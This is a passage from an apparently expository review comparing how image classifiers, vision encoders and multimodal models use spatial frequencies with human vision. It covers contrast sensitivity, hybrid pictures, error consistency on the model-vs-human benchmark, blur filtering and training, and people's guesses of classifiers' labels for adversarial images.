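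Cai and colleagues did no extra training. They tested encoders, the parts of models that turn a picture into a long list of numbers called features. The encoders came from foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks, such as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. Each encoder received a pair of pictures, for example a faint patch of grating and a plain grey field, and the researchers measured the angle between the two sets of features:

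$$S = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T \cdot F_R}{\|F_T\|\,\|F_R\|}\right)$$

F_T and F_R are the features of the test picture and the reference picture. S is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The researchers did not round the input brightness values to the usual 256 steps, because those steps are often larger than the faintest contrast a person can detect.

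If an encoder had human contrast sensitivity, gratings at the human threshold would produce about the same S at every frequency, and S would rise as the contrast rose above that threshold. Cai and colleagues scored this with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, and scored masking, the detection of one pattern on top of another, in the same way. To test contrast constancy, they found the contrasts at which gratings of different frequencies produced the same response, and calculated the error relative to human matches. They compared 43 encoders, a baseline with no encoder, and ColorVideoVDP, a video quality measure with an explicit model of human vision.

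| Test | Best encoder | No encoder | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a grey grating (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Detecting a grating on a grating (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Detecting a grating on noise (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Matching visible contrasts (lower is better) | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.260 |

None of the 43 encoders followed the human contrast sensitivity function. Some, including DINOv2, had a roughly band-pass response, but others responded irregularly from one frequency to the next. Only nine beat the baseline at detecting grey gratings, though that test may be harsh, since even ColorVideoVDP scored 0.55.

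The models matched people far better on masking than on detection, especially DINOv2 and some versions of OpenCLIP. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs contain many patterns on top of other patterns but few faint patterns on blank backgrounds, so a network trained on them learns about masking but little about detection. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP also roughly followed the human data on contrast constancy, but this is weaker evidence of a match than it appears, because a grating's contrast in pixels does not depend on its frequency and only one encoder had a smaller error than the baseline.

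A perceptual-distance measure in *JLD* (2026), built on a frozen encoder without human judgements, also matches human vision only in part. Like human vision, it is less sensitive where the background is textured, and less sensitive to fine oblique gratings than to horizontal and vertical ones. But its sensitivity to brightness differences peaks at a lower spatial frequency than people's.

### Asking multimodal models what they see

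Multimodal language models can answer questions, so Hernández-Cámara and colleagues gave them a version of the human experiment. They made images of noise limited to one frequency band, varied the contrast, and asked each model whether there was a pattern in the image. They used 25 wordings of the question, with words such as "texture" or "structure" in some of them. For each frequency and wording, they fitted the proportion of "yes" answers at contrast c with

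$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

and took the contrast at which P is 0.5, which is α(ln 2)^(1/β), as the threshold.

The eight models' curves all correlated positively with the human curve, with correlations ranging from 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter version. No model matched people in both the shape of the curve and the level of sensitivity. The 3-billion-parameter version came closest in shape but was among the furthest from people in absolute sensitivity. Most of the shortfall in sensitivity was at low frequencies.

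The wording mattered considerably, especially for the InternVL2.5 models. Wording effects are a problem for any yes-or-no test, because an observer who becomes more willing to answer "yes" appears more sensitive without seeing any better.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested 15 newer open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, on hybrid pictures like those of Schyns and Oliva, but with objects instead of scenes. The models chose the best description from 16 options, and people chose from eight. Among answers that matched one of the two objects, people chose the coarse object 79.5 per cent of the time. No model did so more than 61.0 per cent of the time, and the two Gemma models chose the fine-detail object more often.

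These percentages depend on where the experimenters divided the frequencies. They set the boundary at 15 per cent of the maximum frequency, or about 34 cycles per image in their 448-pixel pictures. In a follow-up with four of the models, all four chose the fine-detail object at least 98.7 per cent of the time when the boundary was at 5 per cent, and the coarse object more than 92 per cent of the time when it was at 30 per cent. The human participants looked at the pictures on their phones, where fine detail is harder to see, so screen size may explain some of the gap between people and models.

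The models' preference also depends on how finely they divide a picture. A multimodal model converts a picture into visual tokens, each summarising a small region. Gemma-4-E4B normally uses up to 1,120 tokens per picture, and with that setting it named the coarse object 42.1 per cent of the time. When Gavrikov and colleagues limited it to 70 tokens, without changing its weights, it named the coarse object 80.5 per cent of the time, about as often as people do. Asking for the coarse object had much less effect. Even with optimised wording, the four models tested named it at most 67.5 per cent of the time. Adding a few trained tokens to the input of two of these models raised the figure to about 99 per cent.

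In *ResVision*, the AllSpark Team (2026) examined what survives this conversion in Qwen3.8, where each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. They tried to reconstruct patterns of different frequencies from the tokens with a linear decoder. The share of the original variance it recovered fell to half at 0.77 cycles per token, or one light-dark cycle every 41.6 pixels. They also compared pairs of gratings that were identical except that the light and dark stripes were swapped. At 2 cycles per token, the representations of the two gratings were very different after the encoder's first stage but nearly identical in the final tokens.

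For a picture 448 pixels wide, the limit of 0.77 cycles per token is about 11 cycles per image, and it rises to 22 if the picture is enlarged to twice the width. In one example, the model counted three stripes on a shoe that had four, but answered correctly after the researchers enlarged the whole photograph. The frequencies that a model of this kind relies on, measured in cycles per image, therefore depend on the number of pixels, much as they depend on viewing distance for a person.

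Shrinking a picture can also help models when the important content is coarse. *SemVink* (2025) reports that vision-language models missed content hidden in pictures of 512 to 1,440 pixels but found it when the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. *SMSP* (2026) attributes failures with hidden characters to the models' tendency to focus on high-frequency background detail. Both results agree with the effect of reducing Gemma's tokens.

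### Why the tests disagree

The tests put different questions to a model, and a human-like answer to one does not imply a human-like answer to the others.

| Test | What it measures | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in one band | Where interference harms recognition | About 1 octave | 2.3 octaves or more |
| Faint gratings | How little contrast produces a response | Peak at 2 to 4 cycles per degree | Some band-pass, many irregular |
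| Hybrid pictures | Which band decides the answer when two conflict | 79.5% coarse | At most 61.0% coarse |
| Spectrum of adversarial perturbations | Where small changes do the most harm | No direct equivalent | Mostly high frequencies |

Wolff and colleagues cite both the human-like sensitivity curves and the finding that networks use too wide a band of spatial frequencies. These findings are compatible because detection and recognition differ in people too.

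The human sensitivity curve peaks at lower frequencies than the channel people use to recognize objects. Cai and colleagues assumed a screen with 60 pixels per degree, a choice they call arbitrary. On that assumption, the human peak of 2 to 4 cycles per degree is about 7 to 15 cycles per image in a 224-pixel picture, while the recognition channel is at 28 to 56. A network with a human-like sensitivity peak would therefore seem to rely on frequencies that are too low if that peak were compared with the human recognition channel.

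Masking may make a network's channel look wider than the band of frequencies the network relies on. Most of the 76 networks were trained on clean colour photographs, so unfamiliar noise may disrupt their calculations even at frequencies that contribute little to their answers. Removing frequencies from a picture avoids this problem, and Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tried both methods on two InternVL3 models. Both did the most damage near the frequencies where the model's sensitivity curve peaked, although noise did more damage overall. This supports the masking method, but only for two models, both with band-pass curves.

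People's strong preference for the coarse object in the hybrid pictures is also puzzling. The boundary of 34 cycles per image runs through the middle of the human channel, so masking gives little reason to expect such a preference. Small phone screens probably explain part of it. The pictures also differed, because Gavrikov and colleagues cropped theirs closely around the object, which makes the object's features larger and lowers their frequency in cycles per image. Photographs also have most of their contrast at low frequencies, so the coarse object had more contrast than the fine one.

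Adversarial perturbations are the least direct guide to what a model relies on. Subramanian and colleagues expected to find an unusual channel in networks because Haohan Wang and others had found in 2020 that perturbations generally have most of their power at high frequencies. But a pattern with equal power in every grating also has most of its power at high frequencies, because there are more fine gratings than coarse ones. In a 224-pixel picture, about 80 per cent of such a pattern's power lies above 56 cycles per image.

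In photographs, a grating's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its spatial frequency. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these amplitudes, with equal weights at 5 and 50 cycles per image. The grating at 50 cycles then contributes about a tenth as much to the score as the one at 5. An attacker with an l2 limit would still put equal strength into both, because a unit of change affects the score equally at either frequency. The perturbation would contain plenty of fine detail even though the classifier's ordinary answers depended mostly on coarse structure.

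## Does frequency matching make a model fail on the same images as people?

Blurring images to remove fine detail makes the failures of almost every image classifier tested more like people's. In the main experiment, blurring raised agreement between a model and people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. But those people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, and the best blur removes most of the frequencies that people rely on when they have unlimited time. So although blurring clearly brings a model's failures closer to people's, it is much less certain that the model then uses the same frequencies as people.

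### Measuring agreement on errors

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on entirely different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide. It counts each answer only as right or wrong and applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

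Here p_obs is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, and p_exp is the agreement expected if their failures were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

Suppose a person and a model each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both fail on about 4 pictures, and their chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they both fail on 10, they are both right on 70, so the observed agreement is 0.80 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If they never failed on the same picture, kappa would be −0.25.

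In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed error consistency as a way to compare people with networks. They concede that the name is imprecise, because kappa also counts the pictures that both observers get right. They chose it because people and networks are right most of the time, so their few errors are the best evidence of whether they work in the same way.

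Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. Suppose a model copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some proportion of pictures and succeeds or fails independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the proportion copied. In the example, the model copies the person's result 37.5 per cent of the time and fails on 20 per cent of the rest, so it fails on half of the 20 pictures that the person gets wrong.

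The maximum possible kappa is lower when accuracies differ. If people are right on 72 per cent of pictures and a model on 90 per cent, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 18 per cent, so kappa cannot exceed 0.44. If one observer is always right, kappa is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy. A more accurate model can therefore have a lower kappa simply because it makes too few mistakes to overlap much with people's.

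Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong label. It is also a kappa, but only over the pictures that both get wrong:

$$\text{MA} = \frac{\tilde p_o - \tilde p_e}{1 - \tilde p_e}, \qquad \tilde p_e = \sum_i \hat p_i^{(A)}\, \hat p_i^{(B)}$$

The term p̃_o is the share of these pictures on which the wrong labels match, and p̂_i is how often each observer gives label i on them. Suppose the person and the model choose the same wrong label on 4 of the 10 pictures they both get wrong, and each uses ten labels equally often. Chance agreement is then 0.1, and misclassification agreement is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 0.33. Error consistency would be 0.375 even if none of the wrong labels matched.

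### The benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from model-vs-human, a benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues published with *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). It has 17 datasets, most of them harder than ordinary photographs. Five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures in the style of a painting, and pictures whose shape and texture conflict. The other twelve contain altered photographs, for example with added noise, lower contrast, rotation or filtering, often at several strengths.

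Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) report in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* that 90 people completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory with a calibrated screen. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited the later stages of visual processing, and the observer chose one of 16 categories. Models sort the same pictures into the same categories. A model's final score on the benchmark is its kappa averaged first over the people who saw each version of a dataset, then over distortion strengths, and finally over datasets.

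Individual kappas are imprecise. Typically four to six people saw each dataset, and each version of a dataset contains 160 to 640 pictures. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing trials at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa each time. In simulations with 400 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, about as large as the difference between people and models in the original benchmark study. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75 per cent.

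Klein and colleagues then reanalysed the 52 models in the original study. People still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them, but every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. A small difference between models, such as 0.26 against 0.28, is therefore weak evidence that one agrees with people more than the other. A change that appears across many datasets and models is more convincing.

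### Blurring the test pictures

Wolff and colleagues compared the models' answers to blurred pictures with people's answers to the originals. They used a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation σ, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur.

The researchers' main model was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer trained on captioned pictures. It divides each picture into patches 14 pixels wide and classifies the picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the categories. The researchers also tried shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again, and applying a filter that they optimised for error consistency.

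| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred (σ = 2.5 pixels) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, optimised filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| ViT-22B, original pictures | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
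| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The blur cut the gap in error consistency between the model and the human average by 60 per cent, from 0.15 to 0.06. It also brought the model's shape bias and accuracy exactly to the human averages. Error consistency rose for every type of distortion in the benchmark. Nearly all the other models also improved, including convolutional networks and smaller versions of OpenCLIP. The effect was strongest in OpenCLIP models with small patches, perhaps because small patches make a model depend more on fine texture.

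As the blur grew stronger, error consistency rose to a peak and then fell, while shape bias kept rising. A model's shape bias can therefore move closer to people's while its errors become less like theirs. One reason is that shape bias counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, so a model can score highly even if most of its answers match neither.

Part of the rise in error consistency might come from the loss of accuracy alone, since kappa is easier to raise when a model is about as accurate as people. But the average accuracies were already close, at 0.78 and 0.72, so kappa could have reached 0.84, far above the model's 0.28. Wolff and colleagues also tried high-pass filters, which greatly reduced accuracy and left error consistency low, so a loss of accuracy is not enough by itself. Because those filters did much more damage than the blur, a better control would lower the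 model's accuracy to 0.72 without removing fine detail.

The blurred model could fail on the same images as people but give different wrong labels. Wolff and colleagues report error consistency, shape bias and accuracy, but not misclassification agreement, which would show how often the wrong labels match.

### Searching for the best filter

Wolff and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to choose how much of each frequency to keep, in every direction, rather than assuming that the best filter would be a blur. The model itself stayed fixed. For each picture, they worked out whether a model that agreed as closely as possible with the human observers would be right or wrong, and the procedure adjusted the filter to produce that result. When the result should be wrong, the target was the wrong label to which the fixed model already gave the highest probability, not the label that people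 had given.

The result was a low-pass filter with an error consistency of 0.38. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers fitted the filter's 12,544 adjustable values to fewer than 12,000 pictures and then scored it on the same pictures. To limit overfitting, they smoothed the filter and added a penalty that pushed all its values towards zero. The penalty may favour a low-pass filter, because photographs contain little contrast at high frequencies and setting the filter's values there to zero barely worsens the fit. The optimised filter supports the simpler result, but the difference between 0.37 and 0.38 is too small to matter.

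The researchers also tested the human contrast sensitivity function directly as a filter. Kelly's measurements, on which they relied, describe gratings that flicker at a steady rate, whereas the benchmark pictures appeared once and vanished. A single flash of duration T contains a mixture of flicker rates, so they combined the sensitivities S at all rates f_t:

$$S_{\text{flash}}(f, T) = \left[\int S(f, f_t)^2\, T^2\, \text{sinc}^2(\pi f_t T)\, df_t\right]^{1/2}$$

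The sinc term gives the strength of each flicker rate in the flash. They set T to 0.2 seconds and converted cycles per degree to cycles per image by assuming each picture was 3 degrees wide. They also set the filter's value at zero frequency to 1 by hand, because the formula would otherwise have removed the picture's average brightness.

This filter raised error consistency to 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the score with the best blur. Wolff and colleagues also compared the curve with Gaussian filters of different widths. The closest match had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, which had also given the best error consistency. They conclude that blurring works because it gives the model roughly the information that reaches a person's visual cortex.

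The two values of σ agree, which is good evidence for this explanation because the human curve doesn't depend on the models. But the explanation also assumes that networks already have the human sensitivity curve for long viewing times and need the blur only to adjust for short ones. Cai and colleagues tested 43 encoders, including several versions of OpenCLIP, and none followed the human curve. Shrinking the pictures scored nearly as well as blurring them, and many filters that remove roughly the same range of fine detail would probably score about as well.

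### Explaining Imagen's score

Before this experiment, the highest error consistency on the benchmark belonged to Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text. Jaini and colleagues had turned it into a classifier. They added noise to a test picture and had the model remove the noise once for each category, with the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the category's name. The category whose reconstruction came closest to the original picture was the answer:

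$$\hat y = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t \,\|x - \tilde x(x_t, y, t)\|^2\right]$$

In this formula, x is the picture, x_t is the picture with noise level t, x̃ is the reconstruction and w_t is the weight for noise level t. Imagen's error consistency of 0.31 and shape bias of 99 per cent suggested that learning to generate pictures makes a model's vision more like people's. These results also fitted an old theory that human vision works by modelling how the world produces images.

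Wolff and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The version of Imagen that Jaini and colleagues used takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, which can hold at most 32 cycles across. When Wolff and colleagues shrank OpenCLIP's input images to the same size, its error consistency rose to 0.35, above Imagen's, although OpenCLIP does not generate images.

The other generative models in the earlier study support this explanation for error consistency. They received larger images and showed no visible advantage over the non-generative CLIP model, which scored between 0.26 and 0.28. Stable Diffusion, which received images of 512 by 512 pixels, scored 0.26, and Parti, at 256 by 256, scored 0.23.

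Shape bias is harder to explain this way, because Stable Diffusion's was 93 per cent and Parti's 92 per cent even though neither had lost fine detail through shrinking. Jaini and colleagues suspected that removing noise favours coarse structure, because the reconstructions usually lacked texture. They tested part of this idea by training a ResNet-50 on pictures with the same kind of noise. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 57 per cent and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.24. When the test pictures were noisy too, shape bias reached 78 per cent, but error consistency fell to 0.18 and accuracy to 0.43. Wolff and colleagues obtained a shape bias of 80 per cent from a standard ResNet-101 just by blurring its input.

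The experiment shows that low resolution is enough to produce scores like Imagen's in another model, but not how Imagen itself would score with larger pictures.

### The highest possible score

A model can reach a higher error consistency with people than the human average of 0.43. Suppose several people all fail on the same 10 of 100 pictures, and each also slips on 10 others that nobody else misses. Any two of them would have a kappa of 0.375. A model that failed only on the 10 common pictures would have a kappa of 0.62 with each person, because it would share their systematic errors without adding slips.

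Wolff and colleagues calculated the true maximum from the human answers. For a model with accuracy p and a person with accuracy q, who are both right on a share r of the pictures, kappa can be written as

$$\kappa = \frac{2(r - pq)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

If the model's accuracy is fixed, only r can change, and each picture the model gets right adds a fixed amount to the average kappa. Pictures that most people got right add the most. The best possible model with that accuracy is therefore right on the pictures that add the most and wrong on the rest. Repeating this calculation for every accuracy and combining the results across the benchmark gives a frontier of the best achievable combinations of accuracy and error consistency.

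The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. Above that accuracy, the maximum falls, reaching 0 when the model is always right. The blurred OpenCLIP model is well below this limit, so a better method could raise both its accuracy and its error consistency. But a model far more accurate than people cannot fail on all the images they get wrong, so a developer who wants it to fail as people do has to give up some correct answers.

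### Two meanings of matching

The blur that works best does not match the channel that people use to recognise objects. A Gaussian blur multiplies the amplitude of a grating with f cycles per pixel by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

With σ at 2.5 pixels, the amplitude falls to half at 0.075 cycles per pixel, or about 17 cycles per image in a 224-pixel-wide image. As a check, the same formula gives about 5 cycles per image for a σ of 8 pixels, close to the figure of 6 that Jang and Tong (2024) give for that blur in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*.

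| Cycles per image | Cycles per degree in a picture 3 degrees wide | Amplitude left after the blur |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.3 | 89% |
| 14 | 4.7 | 62% |
| 28 | 9.3 | 15% |
| 56 | 18.7 | 0.04% |

In the masking experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, noise disrupted people's recognition most between about 28 and 56 cycles per image. The blur removes at least 85 per cent of the amplitude throughout that band, and about 98 per cent at its centre, so it leaves the model mostly with frequencies lower than those people used in the experiment. Wolff and colleagues say their result agrees with the proposal to narrow a network's channel to the human one. Both imply that networks use too much high-frequency detail, but they place the useful band at different frequencies.

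Viewing time may explain part of the conflict, because only the people in the masking experiment had long enough to make full use of fine detail. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer exposures because they expected people to make too few mistakes for a reliable kappa, with a larger share of those mistakes coming from lapses of attention and slips in responding. With longer exposures, people would also have time to move their eyes around the picture. The blur that suits people who see a picture for a fifth of a second may therefore be too strong for people who have time to study it.

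The size of the pictures may matter too. In a picture 3 degrees wide, the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image is at 9 to 19 cycles per degree, well above the peak of human contrast sensitivity. People in the masking experiment took part online, so the width of their pictures in degrees wasn't controlled. If their pictures were 6 degrees wide, the same band would be at 5 to 9 cycles per degree, where people are much more sensitive to contrast. The two groups could then have relied on similar frequencies in cycles per degree but different ones in cycles per image.

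The methods also differ. Filtering and masking gave different frequency bands even for letters. The masking experiment used low-contrast pictures, in which fine detail was much fainter than in most of the benchmark images.

Error consistency could also rise even if the model and people use different frequencies. Small objects, cluttered backgrounds and unusual views make a picture hard for almost any observer that lacks fine detail. A blurred model may fail on these pictures because it has lost the detail, and a person may fail because 200 milliseconds is too short to use it. Running the masking test on the blurred model would show which frequencies it relies on. Comparing it with people at several viewing times would show whether the blur that best matches their errors becomes weaker as they get more time.

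### Training on blurred pictures

Researchers have more often added blur during training, hoping that the network will learn to use coarse structure and keep using it on sharp pictures. Jang and Tong trained eight convolutional networks in three ways. The first used only sharp pictures. The second used a mixture based on how often objects are out of focus in daily life, with 69 per cent of pictures sharp and most of the others only slightly blurred. The third used equal proportions of pictures with a blur σ of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

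The strongly blurred training set raised shape bias to more than 60 per cent. It also raised accuracy and error consistency on the 17 benchmark datasets, and the realistic mixture had a smaller effect. But Wolff and colleagues note that the error consistency of these networks stayed well below 0.2. Comparing this with 0.37 is not entirely fair, because OpenCLIP started at 0.28, while Jang and Tong's networks were older designs trained on greyscale ImageNet images. Even so, training on blurred images improved error consistency only modestly.

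Blurring pictures only at test time removes fine detail that the network learned to use, so it fails on pictures that are hard to recognize without that detail. Training on blurred pictures teaches the network to recognize them without fine detail, which can remove those failures. When the network then receives a sharp picture, it can still use high frequencies that a person would barely see in 200 milliseconds.

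Blur training does not give a network a narrow, human-like frequency channel either. Jang and Tong measured how individual units in the networks responded to gratings. Blur training shifted the units' preferences toward lower frequencies, but in most networks it also widened the range of frequencies they responded to.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida reached a more cautious conclusion in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023). Networks trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures tolerated blur about as well as people, but their recognition of overall shape improved only slightly or not at all. They also did not combine coarse and fine information as the human visual cortex does. Starting with blurred pictures and moving to sharp ones helped little.

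Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, found that the order did matter when training followed human development more closely. Their training pictures changed gradually over 300 passes through the data to imitate vision from birth to the age of 25. Early pictures were blurred, pale in colour and low in visible contrast. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the researchers removed every frequency component whose power was below a threshold that fell with the simulated age t in months:

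$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\, 1)}$$

P_max is the strongest component in the picture, C_t is human contrast sensitivity at that age as a proportion of its adult peak, and β and λ control how strict the threshold is and how quickly it falls. All tests used sharp pictures.

A ResNet-50 trained normally on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. One version of the developmental diet raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. A stricter version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the version that most favoured shape reached 0.90. Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the stages.

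Contrast contributed far more to shape bias than blur did. Shape bias was 0.73 with only the contrast changes, 0.41 with only the blur, and 0.85 with all three changes. Lu and colleagues argue that weak components mostly carry texture, even at low frequencies, so removing them forces the network to learn shape. Spatial frequency still matters, because the weakest components in photographs are mostly the high-frequency ones. The contrast threshold therefore also works as a low-pass filter whose cut-off depends on the picture.

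These networks are more human-like in their use of shape and in how their accuracy declines as blur increases. However, Lu and colleagues did not report error consistency, and the blurring experiments show that it can fall while shape bias rises. Two observers can also have the same accuracy at every level of blur and still fail on different pictures. The developmental diet is therefore a promising way to make failures more human-like, but the published scores are not enough to tell whether it does.

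*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes networks that learned from videos with infant-like colour, sharpness and continuity over time. These networks were more accurate on corrupted images, but that result also doesn't show that they fail on the same images as people.

### How difficulty changes the ranking

A single average over the benchmark can hide large differences between easy and hard pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped the benchmark by how hard each distortion was for people. They converted each human accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and measured how far a distortion moved people from their normal performance:

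$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}} - \bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation on undistorted pictures, which was 0.28. The average logit on those pictures was 2.14, equivalent to about 89 per cent accuracy. A distortion that lowered people's accuracy to 50 per cent, where the logit is 0, would score about −7.6.

The scores fell into four groups. Pictures in the first group were about as easy as undistorted ones, those in the second were moderately difficult, and those in the third were severely difficult. In the fourth, people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the fourth group when they ranked models, because people's errors on those pictures had little in common.

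They tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. They scored each model by averaging its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then dividing by the agreement between people. On moderately difficult pictures, vision-language models and convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate. On severely difficult pictures, vision transformers were as human-like as vision-language models, and convolutional networks were less human-like than both. With severe blur or noise, the error consistency of convolutional networks with people was close to zero.

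The change of order matters for frequency matching because a filter could bring a model close to people on moderately hard pictures and help much less on very hard ones. A convolutional network may agree with people on mildly degraded pictures because texture and shape still indicate the same answer, even though it relies more on texture. Once the distortion destroys the texture, the agreement disappears. Wolff and colleagues found that blurring helped for every type of distortion, but they did not separate the gains by difficulty.

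People and models can also differ in the wrong labels they give. With very low contrast, people agreed strongly on which pictures they could not recognise but agreed little on the wrong labels. With severe blur, people often made the same wrong guesses, but models matched those guesses poorly. Of the high-pass, low-pass and low-contrast pictures that Xu and colleagues compared in detail, the low-pass (blurred) ones showed the largest gap between how well two people agreed on wrong labels and how well a person and a model did. The people in that comparison also saw blurred pictures, so the result does not apply directly to a model with blurred input and a person looking at the original. It does suggest that giving a model and a person the same coarse information is not enough to make them mistake the object for the same thing.

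Some models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement on moderately difficult pictures, but none approached it on the two measures overall. For almost every model, one person's failure on a picture predicted another person's failure better than it predicted the model's. None of the 31 models had a filter matched to human vision, so frequency matching would have to close this gap, particularly on pictures where people make the same mistake.

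## How well can people anticipate the errors of image classifiers?

People who know that a classifier has mislabelled a picture can often pick out the label it gave from a short list, but they are poor at predicting that it will make a mistake. In two experiments, people predicted whether the network ResNet-50 would choose the correct label or another one. They anticipated only about a quarter to a third of its errors, whereas random guessing would have anticipated half. They mostly expected the network to choose the label they would have chosen themselves. People did better in experiments on unusual photographs, and explanations of a network's decisions can help, though they also have a drawback. All of these experiments used classifiers that are now old.

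### Guessing a classifier's wrong label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments on whether people can work out how a classifier labeled an adversarial image. They told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and in all but one experiment they asked participants to guess its answers. They recruited 200 people for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the last. After they removed people who quit or clicked through too quickly, between 161 and 368 remained in each.

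The first four experiments used 48 fooling images, abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm produced to make AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, assign them to familiar categories. For example, AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel". In Experiment 1, people saw each image with AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. In Experiment 2, the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". In Experiment 3a, people chose from all 48 labels. In Experiment 3b, they chose from the same labels, but the question was "What is this?"

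The other experiments used different attacks:

- In Experiment 4, people saw eight pictures resembling television static and picked the one that best matched a label such as "robin".
- In Experiment 5, people saw 100 handwritten digits that someone had altered until the network LeNet misread them, and guessed which of the other nine digits it had reported.
- Experiment 6 used 22 photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner. With such a patch, Inception V3, another convolutional network, labelled a subway train "milk can".
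- Experiment 7 used 106 computer-rendered objects whose surface texture misled Inception V3 from several angles. It labelled an orange "power drill", for instance.

Mean agreement in the table is the average share of pictures for which a person chose the classifier's label. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated it from Zhou and Firestone's published data.

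| Experiment | Choice | Chance | Mean agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fooling images | Classifier's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| 2. Fooling images | Classifier's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| 3a. Fooling images | 48 labels, guess the classifier's | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| 3b. Fooling images | 48 labels, name the picture | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
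| 4. Television static | Eight pictures for one label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| 5. Altered digits | Nine digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| 6. Photographs with a noise patch | Classifier's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 7. Rendered objects | Classifier's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The instructions told participants that a classifier had given a surprising answer for every picture, so these experiments test only whether people can guess which wrong label it gave, not whether they can foresee an error.

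In Experiments 3a and 3b, people who tried to think like the machine matched it on 10.1 per cent of the pictures, and people who just named what they saw matched it on 10.0 per cent. Trying to think like the classifier apparently did not help people anticipate its answers.

### The dispute over how well people do

Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition about classifiers is more reliable than most people had assumed. They relied mainly on the last column of the table, the share of participants who agreed with the classifier more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues point out that this measure treats someone who matched the classifier on 2 of 48 pictures the same as someone who matched it on all 48. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who matched it on exactly one picture. If blindfolded participants had chosen among the 48 labels at random, the share counted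 as agreeing would have been

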